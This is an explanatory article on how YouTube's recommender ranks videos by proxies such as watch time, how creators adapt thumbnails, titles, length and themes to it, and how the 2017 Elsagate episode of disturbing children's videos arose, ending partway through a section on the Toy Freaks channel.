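# How creators adapt to recommendation algorithms, and the 2017 Elsagate episode on YouTube

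## How does YouTube choose what to recommend, and who makes the videos?

YouTube is Google's video-sharing service, and anyone with an account can upload a video. Software called a recommender picks and orders the videos a viewer sees next. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, wrote in 2021 that these suggestions drive more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do. Creators are the people and companies that make and upload the videos, from a parent with a phone to a studio with a hundred staff.

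A recommender works from engagement, meaning measurable actions such as clicking, watching, liking and commenting. It cannot observe whether a video did a viewer any good. Creators can see which of their videos get shown widely, and many make more of the same. In 2017 parents and reporters drew attention to an extreme case, known as Elsagate, in which channels put characters such as Peppa Pig, Spider-Man and Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* into violent, sexual or frightening scenes, in videos that reached small children. It is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the software that chose the videos and how much from creators who had worked out what the software rewarded.

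### From a huge catalogue to a short list

Recommendations appear mainly on the homepage, in the "Up next" panel beside a playing video, and in Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical clips. Each uses somewhat different information. According to YouTube's help pages for viewers, the homepage relies mostly on what the viewer has watched, while "Up next" relies mostly on the video now playing.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), is the classic public description of YouTube's recommendation system. The system worked in two stages. A first model, the candidate generator, cut a catalogue of millions of videos down to a few hundred that the viewer might plausibly watch, based largely on what people with similar histories had watched. A second model scored those few hundred using far more information about each video and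 the viewer, and the viewer saw the highest-scoring videos first. The engineers split the work because the second model would have been too slow to run on the whole catalogue.

The score was roughly the number of minutes YouTube expected the viewer to watch if it showed them that video. Engineers trained the ranking model on past showings and weighted each click by the time the person then spent watching. If one viewer in ten clicks on video A and watches for ten minutes, while one in four clicks on video B and watches for two, A averages one minute per showing and B half a minute. A therefore ranks higher, even though fewer people click on it.

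The models have grown since then. *GenRec* (2026), a paper by Netflix engineers on their own recommender, notes that Google's PLUM system adapts a pretrained large language model to recommendation at YouTube's scale. The basic steps are still similar, as Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described them in a September 2026 interview reported by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate videos and ranks them for that person in that session. Beaupré said YouTube "pushes" new uploads to an audience only through notifications, although creators often think it does so more generally. For a channel with no viewing history, parts of the system match what a video seems to be about with what people like to watch. If YouTube finds no interested audience, it stops showing the video.

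### What the score has stood for

YouTube has changed the goal of its ranking several times. Around 2008, according to Goodrow, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page, which few people watched videos from. It then moved to personal suggestions and used clicks as a main sign that a viewer wanted a video, but videos could easily attract clicks without giving viewers what they wanted. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan in 2011 who wants Wimbledon highlights, clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, and each time finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that counts clicks would record each of those videos as a success.

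In March 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time, the minutes people spend viewing, in its suggested videos, and it later did the same in search results. Goodrow recalled that views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. In a 2012 post to creators, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more must be happier with what they have found, and said that longer viewing also gave its partners more chances to earn revenue. The recommender favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched afterwards. Some creators were already shortening or stretching their videos to suit the new measure, and YouTube advised them to stop.

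Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people don't always value what they watch. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson would have been a better use of the evening. So YouTube began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so for most viewings YouTube uses a model to predict the rating the person would have given. YouTube's engineers hold back some real answers to check the predictions.

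YouTube also overrides these signals for some kinds of video. Since 2011, six years before Elsagate, it has used classifiers, programs that sort videos into categories, to keep racy or violent material out of recommendations. In 2015 it began to demote sensational tabloid videos on homepages. Goodrow reported that demoting such videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not demoting them. The figure is small and comes from the company itself, but it suggests that a video can attract a click and still reduce viewing on YouTube over the following weeks.

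YouTube tells creators on its help page that the algorithm has two goals, to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. It advises them to think about their audience instead of the algorithm. In a one-page summary, YouTube groups the evidence about a video's performance into three categories. "Appeal" is whether people click when they see the video, "engagement" is how long they stay, and "satisfaction" is measured by likes, dislikes and surveys. Beaupré said in 2026 that the aim is long-term value to the user, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. The weights also vary. Minutes watched may count for more on a television, and a "like" may count for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easy.

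PPC Land pointed out that the interview came without supporting data, and that a YouTube employee asked the questions on a channel YouTube runs. Outsiders therefore know which signals YouTube uses but not how much weight each one gets. They cannot tell, for instance, how far a poor predicted rating would pull down a video that people watch for a long time. They can be more confident that YouTube tunes the system constantly, since Beaupré spoke of hundreds of experiments running at any moment. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), a paper on one production video recommender, reports a sitewide rise of 0.09% in "satisfied engagement" as a gain, which gives a sense of how fine the adjustments get.

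### Who makes the videos, and how they earn

In 2013 Vinoth Chandar, an engineer in India, animated a nursery rhyme for his young daughter and put it on YouTube, where it drew more than 300,000 views within weeks. That video grew into ChuChu TV, a business that now runs a network of channels in several languages. Its main channel has about 98 million subscribers. In children's video on YouTube, companies of that size compete with people working alone for the same places in the recommendations.

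Creators earn money mostly through the YouTube Partner Program, which had more than 3 million members when YouTube (2026) announced changes to it in August. To share in advertising income, a channel currently needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year (24,000 full viewings of a ten-minute video) or 10 million views of Shorts in the past 90 days, according to YouTube's page on earning money. From 1 February 2027, new applicants will need twice as many hours or Shorts views, but the subscriber requirement will stay the same, according to Music Business Worldwide's *New YouTube creators will need 8,000 watch hours to start earning* (2026). A lower tier, open from 500 subscribers, lets fans pay a channel directly through memberships and tips. Channels labelled "made for kids" cannot sell memberships.

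Under YouTube's terms on earnings, members receive 55% of the net revenue from ads on their ordinary videos and, for Shorts, 45% of a sum that depends on their share of views. YouTube also puts 30% of its net income from Premium, its ad-free subscription service, into a pool. It divides the pool among creators by watch time and views, then applies the same 55% and 45% shares.

Under these terms, two videos that hold the same audience for the same time earn roughly similar sums, whether or not viewers liked them. Advertisers' preferences complicate this somewhat, since many pay to avoid certain material. YouTube can also demonetize a video or channel, removing its advertising income while leaving it online. Both people and software review each channel before it joins the programme, which YouTube says typically takes about a month. YouTube can still run advertisements on channels outside the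 programme, and it keeps the money. A channel that posts nothing for six months may lose its income, so creators are under some pressure to keep uploading.

### YouTube Kids

In February 2015 YouTube released YouTube Kids, a separate app for children. It has a simplified interface, groups videos under headings such as "Shows", "Music" and "Learning", and lets parents limit screen time or switch off the search box. YouTube relied heavily on automated filtering, though parents could easily think the videos were hand-picked. Malik Ducard, then YouTube's head of family and children's content, acknowledged that staff did not curate the service all the time.

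Within about two months of the launch, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an American advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The group's testers had found unsuitable videos, including some about wine, through the app's search tool, and the "Recommended" page had then used their search history to offer more. Many children watch the ordinary site anyway, on a parent's phone or television.

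### Proxies, and two ways they go wrong

YouTube says it wants to give viewers something of value, but what it can count is clicks, minutes watched and star ratings. A measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal is called a proxy. Divergence is the gap between a video's score on the proxy and its value to the viewer. A quiet, excellent lesson that few people finish has a divergence, and so does a dull video that collects minutes while playing in an empty room.

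Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as quoted by El-Mhamdi and Hoang in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was the narrower claim that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that the popular wording does not distinguish. In its notation, G is the true goal and M is the proxy for it. Applied here, YouTube can see only M and keeps whatever scores above some threshold.

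Start with a fixed supply: a thousand nursery-rhyme videos exist and nobody will ever make another. Each one's watch time reflects how good it is plus some noise, so that

M = G + noise.

One video may have been playing on tablets that parents forgot to switch off. The video with the highest M is probably both better and luckier than average, so its score probably overstates its value. If value and noise are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, the winner's true value will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variant and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, because picking by M still beats picking at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the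 scores are can discount them. Discounting makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't show which of two videos with equal scores was the lucky one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that Goodhart's law is very weak when the noise follows a bell curve. But if the noise follows a power law, a distribution in which huge values are much more common, and its extremes are more frequent than those of true value, then among the top scorers a higher M goes with a lower G. For example, a ten-hour loop of one song that runs while a child sleeps could beat every good three-minute video on minutes watched. The loop also illustrates the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection reaches a region where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Minutes watched may track enjoyment quite well among short songs but hardly at all among ten-hour loops.

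In both of these cases the videos stayed the same. In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, the party in charge does something that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If YouTube made the next video start automatically, watch time would rise but would reveal less about what viewers had chosen. Their adversarial variant involves other people who know the measure and have their own goals. For example, a creator who films toy eggs being opened might learn that minutes count, move the best egg to the end and add five minutes of slow unwrapping. Watch time would go up, children would get nothing extra, and the catalogue would contain a video that would not have existed without the measure. Beaupré described much the same thing from the viewer's side, as staying with a video for a payoff that never comes.

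Payment strengthens the effect. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the story, possibly legendary, of British officials in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras and got cobra breeders. In their simple model of such cases, the bounty adds the official's measure to whatever the other person already wanted:

creator's new goal = creator's old goal + M.

A share of advertising income has this effect on a creator who started out making videos to, say, amuse a daughter. This is not necessarily bad, because the creator can raise M by making better videos. It becomes a problem when gaming, which raises engagement without making the video better for the viewer, is easier.

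In an invented example, two videos are scored out of ten for watch time and for value to a child. Video A gets 6 for watch time and 5 for value, and video B gets 9 and 3. A recommender that picks by watch time shows B, so the child receives 3 points of value when 5 were available. The missing 2 points are selection loss, the value lost because the recommender picks from a given stock by a proxy, watch time. Now A's creator notices B's success and remakes A with more suspense and less content, so that it gets 10 for watch time and 1 for value. The recommender switches to the new A, and the child receives 1. The further 2 points lost are adaptation loss, which arises because the stock itself has changed into an adapted supply. Even a recommender that could measure value directly could now offer the child nothing better than B, at 3. Getting back to 5 would require A's creator to have a reason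 to make the old video again.

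## How do creators fit thumbnails, titles, length and themes to the recommender?

YouTube shows creators how many people clicked on a video after seeing its thumbnail, the still image that represents it in a list, and when viewers stopped watching. Creators can usually use these figures to tell at what point an unsuccessful video lost viewers. They also study popular videos on rival channels, and use both sources when deciding what to make next.

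The most detailed first-hand account of this work is *How To Succeed In MrBeast Production*, a manual for new staff by MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson), whose channel was the largest on YouTube when the manual leaked in August 2024. According to Passionfruit's *‘How to Succeed at MrBeast Production’ Handbook Leaked*, the manual probably dates from 2022, and two former producers confirmed that it was genuine. MrBeast's company is not typical, since a single video can cost more than a million dollars.

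### The adaptation loop

Within an hour of an upload, YouTube shows the creator how the new video's early views rank against those of the channel's previous nine videos.

The creator then looks for reasons in the click-through rate and the retention curve. The click-through rate is the share of people who click after seeing the thumbnail. Half of all channels and videos fall between 2% and 10%, according to *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* (2026), a guide from AIR Media-Tech, a company that works with creators. The retention curve plots how many viewers are still watching at each second. On one of MrBeast's videos, 60 million people clicked and 21 million left within a minute. He thought this was better than most channels manage, and estimated that he would have lost about 40 million with poor lighting and an unplanned opening.

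Next the creator changes something, such as the opening shot or the thumbnail, and compares the new figures with the old ones. Creators also get ideas from rivals. MrBeast phones other YouTubers several times a week to learn what they are testing. The creator keeps whatever does well for the next video and drops the rest. YouTube encourages this approach, telling creators on its advice page *Optimize & evolve* to "Double down on what works, adjust what doesn't".

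Videos can drift a long way through this process without anyone intending it. Suppose a hundred creators make videos for children. Ten happen to use a shocked face in their thumbnails and ninety use a calm one, and the recommender gives the shocked faces 20% more views. Each month every creator copies the style of one video they have come across, and they are more likely to come across a video with more views. The ratio of shocked faces to calm ones then grows by a fifth each month:

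ratio after n months = (10 / 90) × 1.2ⁿ

After a year about half the creators use shocked faces, and after two years about nine in ten do. This happens even if no creator has a theory about the recommender or wants to exploit it. The formula has no term for video quality, so the outcome would be the same if the videos with shocked faces were worse.

Real creators are less passive than this. The 20% advantage would probably shrink as shocked faces became common, because a shocked face stands out only among different expressions. Creators would then have to try something stronger or different.

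### Thumbnails

The reply girls are the best-known early case of creators exploiting the thumbnail. *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*, a 2012 Daily Dot report by Eördögh, describes roughly a dozen young women who spent about eight months posting mindless "replies" to popular videos while wearing low-cut tops. Some automated accounts did the same. The women labelled their videos as responses to the original and used special tags (keywords attached to an upload) so that YouTube listed them beside it. People clicked on the cleavage, and YouTube's related-videos list rewarded clicks at the time. Sources told Eördögh that reply girls earned between a few thousand and $10,000 a month. Many viewers pressed dislike after clicking, but that may have helped the videos, because YouTube reportedly counted a dislike as engagement, just as it did a comment.

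YouTube's related-videos list switched to watch time on 14 March 2012. Most people left reply videos within seconds, so the change seemed likely to hurt those videos. Alejandra Gaitan, who ran the channel TheReplyGirl, kept posting for two weeks to test this. Her replies stayed in the list for one to five hours, down from a day or two, and her views fell from hundreds of thousands to fewer than 10,000.

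The new ranking probably didn't end the practice by itself. Gaitan was already "the last one standing" when it arrived, according to Eördögh in *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls*. Other users had been furious for weeks, YouTube had called the videos spam, and another prominent reply girl had deleted all of hers. The change also affected creators who had never made a reply. Kaleb Nation reported losing at least 15% of his traffic, while the musician Joe Penna gained 15%. Goodrow, then YouTube's engineering director, told WNYC Studios that engineers had been working on the change since the previous year and that the reply girls were not the only reason for it.

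Thumbnails still matter when the recommender favours watch time, because viewers have to start a video before they can watch it. Exaggerated faces are a common way to attract clicks. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, searched YouTube for names and games popular with children aged six to eleven and coded the recommended thumbnails. Common features included shocked or disgusted faces, saturated colours, capital letters and pictures altered to look strange. The team considered clicking on the most eye-catching thumbnail on each screen, but there were so many candidates that they could not agree on a rule for choosing one. They suggest that creators repeat whatever draws clicks, but they studied only the images and did not ask creators about their choices.

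YouTube now compares versions of a thumbnail or title for creators. It introduced the tool for thumbnails in January 2024 (YouTube, 2024) and added titles in December 2025 (Bizz Buzz, *YouTube Introduces A/B Testing for Video Titles and Thumbnails*, 2025). According to YouTube's help page, *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, the creator uploads up to three versions, and YouTube shows them to different viewers over the same period, for up to two weeks. If one version has a clearly larger share of the total watch time, YouTube shows it to everyone from then on. Otherwise the first version stays.

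A plain picture of a toy can therefore beat a shocked face that draws more clicks if the people who click on the toy stay longer, as in YouTube's own ranking. YouTube says it judges by watch time because a good thumbnail helps people avoid wasting time on the wrong video. The test guards against the reply girls' trick, but the shocked face still wins if the people who click on it stay just as long, whether or not they are glad they watched.

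Creators cannot use the tool on videos labeled "made for kids". They can still swap thumbnails by hand or use an outside tool, but YouTube notes that many outside tools test one version after another and often judge by clicks alone. People who make children's videos may therefore be relying on a cruder measure than other creators.

### Titles

Creators choose a title's words partly to attract people and partly to help the software place the video. MrBeast concentrates on attracting people. In his example, nobody would click on "I Spent 50 Hours In My Front Yard", but they would click on "I Spent 50 Hours In Ketchup", which takes about as much work to film. Changing "Spent" to "Survived" would make the title more intriguing. "In general the more extreme the better," he writes. He guesses, with obvious exaggeration, that the ketchup version would be a hundred times as viral. The title and thumbnail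 determine what his staff film, so searching for more clickable titles also changes the videos.

Creators stack keywords to influence the software. In the same 2012 interview, Goodrow explained that YouTube tried to work out what a video was about from its tags and other labels, and from what people watched alongside it. Creators supply the labels, so they can add ones that barely fit the video. An invented example of a stacked title is "Elsa Spider-Man Surprise Eggs Learn Colours Finger Family". Each phrase gives the video another chance to turn up in a search or beside something popular. Adding the words takes no effort, and a nonsensical title will not put off a child who cannot read.

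*YouTube's Algorithm Recommends Disturbing Videos To Kids* (2017), an article in the online-video trade publication Tubefilter, described children's videos that rose to the top of the recommendations by combining the right keywords, the right length and a trending format. The article acknowledged that it was hard to say anything definite about YouTube's algorithm. Its account is plausible, but it does not separate the effect of the keywords from that of the familiar characters they named.

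### Length

A recommender that rewards watch time gives creators a reason to make longer videos, because a five-minute video can add at most five minutes per viewing unless someone replays part of it. Advertising is another reason. YouTube allows ad breaks in the middle of a video only above a minimum length, which it cut from ten minutes to eight in July 2020. Economists have used the ten-minute rule to measure how creators respond to money.

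Padding can raise a video's score even when viewers notice it. If people watch 60% of a five-minute toy review, they watch three minutes. If the creator stretches it to eleven minutes by repeating shots and delaying the verdict, people might watch only 40%, but that is 4.4 minutes, nearly 50% more. The longer video also has room for an advertising break.

MrBeast tells his staff to worry less about the percentage of a video people watch and to keep them watching for as long as possible. His last hundred videos averaged 818 seconds, or about thirteen and a half minutes, and he expects everyone to know which minute they are working on. In a video about surviving for weeks in the woods, he would fit several days into the first three minutes to make viewers wonder how much longer the man could last. A spectacle follows at about three minutes and usually another at six. After that, he believes,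 most people have settled into a "lull" and will sit through weaker material. The result comes last, and the video stops abruptly so that nobody leaves early. This uses the same weakness in the measure as padding does, because suspense keeps people watching through the parts they enjoy less. It would still be unfair to call it padding, since storytellers have always delayed their endings and he also insists on "no dull moments".

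Consultants offer simpler rules. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) studies two Americans who built careers explaining YouTube's algorithm to creators. One of them, Matt Gielen, published a chart meant to show that videos of 10 to 13 minutes did best. It showed each video as a coloured dot, without identifying its maker or subject. Ten minutes was also the minimum length for mid-video advertising at the time, so successful creators may have chosen that length for the money. If so, a beginner who copied it would gain little from the recommender.

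### Themes

The recommender can also influence what creators make videos about. Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, interviewed ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers (people who post video diaries) and nine people from the surrounding industry. One popular vlogger, Melanie, started with beauty videos because she had heard that they easily did well. She had spoken to many other women who felt the same, including a filmmaker who once made fashion videos without caring much about fashion. Astrid, who mostly talks about books, occasionally films a tour of her room or the contents of her bag because those videos get about five times as many views. She was careful to say that she enjoys making them.

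Viewers may have lost the videos that Melanie and the others would otherwise have made. Those videos have no viewing figures, so YouTube could not detect the loss even if it looked for it.

Creators also copy formats, the basic plans of videos. MrBeast likes "stair stepping", in which he lights a one-dollar firework, then a ten-dollar one, and so on up to a world record. In his "last to leave" contests, the last person to step out of a circle wins. Both formats keep the outcome until the end, and anyone can imitate them on a smaller budget. MrBeast drops formats while they still work. He made about a dozen videos giving money to streamers on the live video site Twitch, then stopped although viewers were begging for more. In his view, channels that repeat a format for years always die. Gielen gives nearly the opposite advice, telling creators to stick to a single topic.

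### What creators can see and what they guess

The two men disagree partly because neither can see how the recommender works. Creators know their own click-through rates and retention curves, and they can look up a rival's titles, thumbnails, lengths and view counts. But they don't know how often YouTube showed the rival's video, what score it gave their own, or which videos it would have shown instead. A sudden drop in views might come from a weak thumbnail, good weather or a change to the recommender.

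Creators ask each other how the recommender works. Bishop uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories about recommendation that they share and act on. Her interviewees messaged friends to find out whether everyone was having a terrible week or just them. Rachel Levin, an American beauty vlogger, asked fans to tweet pictures of their subscription pages so she could check whether YouTube was showing them her videos. She got 41 pictures, some of them irrelevant. When another vlogger worried in public that she was posting too much, a colleague reassured her that, according to YouTube's own guidance, there was a reward for uploading 15 minutes a week. Creators who believe in this reward will upload more, whether or not it exists.

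Consultants have more data than most creators, but they face the same limits. Gielen recommended yellow thumbnails, arguing that yellow stimulates two kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye. Matthew Patrick, known as MatPat, had a channel with 11 million subscribers and wanted to know whether recent subscribers counted for more. He considered asking his audience to unsubscribe and resubscribe, but admitted he had never dared. Bishop points out that experts cannot run many of the most informative tests because a bad result would lose them viewers. She calls their blend of data and assumption "algorithmic lore".

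The media scholar Taina Bucher uses a related term, the "algorithmic imaginary", for how people think about algorithms and what algorithms should do. She based the idea on tweets and interviews with 25 ordinary Facebook users, so it is not direct evidence about creators. But she also argues that these beliefs help shape the algorithm, which applies readily to creators. If enough vloggers believe that beauty videos do well and make more of them, the recommender has more beauty videos to offer and more viewing data to learn from.

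Creators who agree on the rules can still respond differently. Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, followed discussions among Instagram influencers in closed Facebook groups. Some tried to gain visibility by building real relationships with followers, and others by simulating them. Cotter (2022), in *Practical knowledge of algorithms*, interviewed 20 members of BreadTube, a loose community of left-wing YouTubers and their viewers. Many thought YouTube rewarded quarrels between channels and punished anyone who missed a week or two of uploads, but they still made a point of promoting smaller channels. One creator said he could see that his interviews with little-known people lost him subscribers, but he intended to keep making them.

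BreadTube creators have political reasons to resist a system they regard as capitalist, and a studio with a hundred salaries to pay might be less willing to resist it. These studies are also too small to show how common any of the behaviour is, but they are good evidence of what creators believe and how they justify their choices.

### When adapting makes a better video

Many changes that raise engagement also improve the video, and a creator who studies a retention curve may simply be learning to make better videos. MrBeast sees no conflict between engagement and quality. He compares two of his videos of almost equal length, one with 120 million views and one with 45 million. Viewers watched the more popular one for 98 seconds longer on average, which he takes as clear proof that they liked it more.

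He is probably right much of the time. He asks his staff to imagine a video called "World's Largest Bouncy Castle", with a thumbnail of a giant yellow castle among tall buildings. The video opens on a red castle in an empty field, and it isn't the world's largest. Viewers would feel cheated and leave, so he requires everyone to know the title and thumbnail before they start work. In this case, wanting people to watch longer leads a creator to deliver what the title and thumbnail promise. This works because viewers can tell when they have been deceived and have something else to watch.

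MrBeast used to interrupt his videos to read out an advertisement, and retention dropped sharply at that point. He then began to work the sponsor into the action, and the drop became much smaller. For the teenage gamers he regards as his typical audience, this is arguably an improvement, since an entertaining scene replaces a dull one. Younger children may not realise that they are watching an advertisement. Mostafavi, in *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads*, quotes the paediatrician Jenny Radesky, who led the thumbnail study, describing some toy videos as "essentially long commercials" that young children cannot recognise as such. A retention curve does not distinguish these children from older viewers who recognise the advertisement and enjoy the scene anyway.

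## What was Elsagate?

The name Elsagate caught on among Reddit users in the summer of 2017. The ending "-gate" suggests a scandal, and many early users of the name suspected a plot. Reporters who looked for the makers of the videos found a group of friends in Canada, some prank-video performers, a Vietnamese studio and a single father who filmed his daughters. Nobody has shown that they worked together, though several were clearly copying one another.

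### From dolls to costumes

The format grew out of toy videos. On 30 August 2014 the channel DisneyCarToys uploaded a scene in which a Spider-Man figure jealously watches an Elsa doll kiss another doll. It drew more than 36 million views within three years, according to *Spider-Man and Elsa Videos / Elsagate* on Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. In the same year some friends in Canada started Toy Monster, a channel of similar toy skits. One of them, identified only as Eric, told Tubefilter that in the summer of 2015 they noticed a handful of channels acting out superhero stories in real life and thought the idea would suit them. They put on costumes, and the skits became their full-time work (*YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa*, 2017).

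Their most popular channel, Webs & Tiaras, grew rapidly the next year. Its video "Spiderman & Frozen Elsa vs Joker!", uploaded on 19 March 2016, got 279 million views in fourteen months. From April the channel ranked among the five most-viewed in the world, with more than 100 million views a week.

In one typical skit, Spider-Man gives Elsa a pearl necklace, Catwoman tries to kill her with a poisoned gumball, and a bubble-blowing battle follows. The skit has music but no dialogue. Phil Ranta, an executive at Studio71, which worked with the group's channels, thought the lack of dialogue helped them abroad because the actors had to tell the story with their bodies. One upload could compete for viewers in every country without translation. The Verge pointed out in February 2017 that the skits were also cheap to make, requiring only a few Halloween costumes, so anybody could copy them. It also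 noted that many plots involved toilets, pregnancy or injections at the doctor's, subjects that small children tend to find funny, frightening or both.

Makers filled their titles and tags with keywords, combining the characters' names with phrases such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", whether or not the videos were educational. klicksafe's *Disturbing YouTube videos with famous child heroes*, advice for parents from a German internet-safety site, also mentions "fidget spinner", a popular toy at the time.

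### The imitators

Davey Orgill, who made Christian family videos, came across the costume format in 2016 and was astonished by its view counts. He and his wife ordered costumes and started a new channel, SuperHero Reality TV, which within three weeks drew 20 million views in 48 hours. Orgill told Tubefilter that they started making a lot of money. He attributed the success to combining everything children like, including giant candy, squirt guns and Spider-Man.

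Other imitators were cruder. The Awl's *The Ballad Of Elsa And Spiderman* followed the research of Ethan and Hila Klein, who ran the commentary channel h3h3Productions. The Kleins found channels that used the same bright thumbnails as Webs & Tiaras but put Elsa in her underwear. They traced one, ToyFamily, to two performers known for aggressive street pranks, who would not admit to running it. The article suggested that the explicit copies were meant to take traffic from the milder originals, since YouTube recommended the copies beside related videos. One such channel drew 80 million views in a month, far more than the pranksters had drawn before.

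These figures don't show that the recommender favored the nastier version. Webs & Tiaras, at 100 million views a week, was getting about 430 million a month, over five times as many. Tubefilter also noticed that although a few sexual or scatological skits had passed a million views, most had only tens of thousands, and suggested that they were either less popular than the wholesome skits or reaching a different audience. The pranksters still had a good reason to switch, because even a small share of this audience was much bigger than the one they had. Creators can therefore fill a popular format with worse material even when that material does less well than the original.

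Sapna Maheshwari of The New York Times linked Super Zeus TV, a channel of counterfeit cartoons, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City. A man who worked for the site confirmed that his partners made the videos and said "a team of about 100 people" was producing them. Later interview requests went unanswered. Amateur investigators concluded that some videos were made with CrazyTalk Animator, an off-the-shelf animation program, and Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017) judged the identification credible. Such programs let animators apply the same stored movements to different characters, which would help explain why so many videos looked nearly identical.

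In November 2017, reporters from Tabloïd, a French-Canadian outlet, tracked the makers of Toy Monster to the south shore of Quebec City. The makers refused to talk, and an actor said anonymously that his contract forbade him to comment. Tabloïd found identical videos on numerous channels that the same people apparently ran. Eric had described a grassroots project among friends with no larger company behind it. That may be true, but by then the friends had contracts, actors and multiple channels. Posting the same video on several channels gave it more chances of being recommended.

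### How the complaints got a name

Buckingham (2018) points out in *The trouble with Peppa Pig* that the British tabloid The Sun had reported on violent Peppa Pig videos more than a year before the scandal broke. *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (BBC, March 2017) described a clip in which a dentist with a huge syringe pulls out Peppa's teeth while she cries. The journalist Laura June had found her three-year-old daughter watching it. The drawing was crude, but close enough to the real programme that the girl mistook it for the original. The BBC found hundreds of similar videos.

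The Reddit forum r/ElsaGate opened on 23 June 2017, the month YouTube changed its rules on the use of children's characters. A moderator called TheLocalGamer wrote that the story would soon be "plastered on every news site". More than 25,000 people joined over the following months, according to Ada Derana's *Inside Elsagate* (2017), a reprint of an article from The Verge. Reporters used the forum for leads because its members found videos that others would have missed.

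On 4 November 2017, The New York Times published Maheshwari's *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters*, about videos that parents had seen in the YouTube Kids app, which then had more than 11 million weekly viewers. Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate* described one video in which well-known characters died in a car crash.

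Two days later the British writer and artist James Bridle published the essay *Something is wrong on the internet* on the blogging site Medium. Maheshwari had mainly shown that bad videos were getting past the filters, and Bridle wanted to know why anyone was making them.

### Bridle's argument

Bridle made the argument again in a TED talk, *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (2018), and at greater length in *The Great Distractor* (2021). The argument starts with the appeal of repetition. One video of a man opening chocolate eggs had 30 million views, and its channel had 8 billion. Small children watch such videos for hours, and views bring advertising money.

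Bridle says the stacked titles are really meant for the software. When some videos become popular, other makers rush to produce more that match the related search terms. In Bridle's view, the demand for these videos comes more from the recommendation algorithm than from children. On this account, the recommender helps create the videos as well as choose them.

The titles then start to determine what happens on screen. If "Finger Family", "superheroes" and "Halloween" are all popular, creators have a reason to film a superhero Halloween finger-family song. Bridle's example is Bounce Patrol, a wholesome children's group with 16.4 million subscribers, whose titles include "Alphabet Superheroes" and "Alphabet Transport". Bridle compares such people to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside, and describes "thousands of workers desperately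 impersonating machines". If creators cannot tell which variation the recommender will pick up, it makes sense to upload many that differ slightly, as a program would. Tubefilter's reply to the 2017 essay noted that the algorithm seemed to favour channels that released many long videos in quick succession, which would encourage this further.

Finally, these kinds of video mix. Nursery rhymes assembled from stock parts share keywords with parodies and trolls' jokes, makers borrow from both, and YouTube's autoplay runs from one to the next. Bridle says it took a dozen steps to get from a cartoon of a counting train to an obscene Mickey Mouse. By then nobody can say who is responsible, and YouTube has too many videos for people to check. The original essay called the result "infrastructural violence", meaning harm caused by the way a system works, whether or not anyone intends it.

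Bridle compares the recommender to a traffic-control system that detects drivers slowing down beside a car crash, treats this as a sign that they like crashes, and arranges more of them. Slowing down is a proxy for interest, and the new crashes correspond to the videos that creators adapt to the recommender.

The claim about copying is well supported. Orgill said that view counts led him to the format, and the pranksters' change of career suggests the same motive. Toy Monster told sceptics that most of its views came from suggested videos, not subscribers, so the recommender did bring most of its audience. The claim that the algorithm, not the child, creates the demand has weaker support. Children watched these videos repeatedly, which is presumably why the recommender promoted them. Bridle could not observe what children would have watched under a different system.

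Bridle also overstates how mysterious the makers were. In the 2018 talk, Bridle said it was impossible to know who was behind the videos, and in the 2021 essay repeated this about the cheapest ones. But Tubefilter had interviewed one of the leading makers nine months before Bridle's first essay, and Maheshwari had spoken to a man connected with a studio in Vietnam. Finding the makers was slow, and reporters did it for only a few channels, which may be why the videos as a whole still looked anonymous.

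### Toy Freaks

Toy Freaks, the best-known channel removed during the scandal, centred on a real family rather than borrowed cartoon characters. Greg Chism, a single father from Illinois, ran the channel and appeared in it with his two young daughters. It had more than 8.5 million subscribers and about 7 billion views. The girls dressed and behaved as babies, spat up food, and often screamed as he frightened them on purpose, according to Newshub's *Disturbing Elsagate, Toy Freaks videos removed from YouTube after abuse allegations* (2017). Some skits belonged to a common genre known as "Bad Baby", in which children throw food and misbehave.

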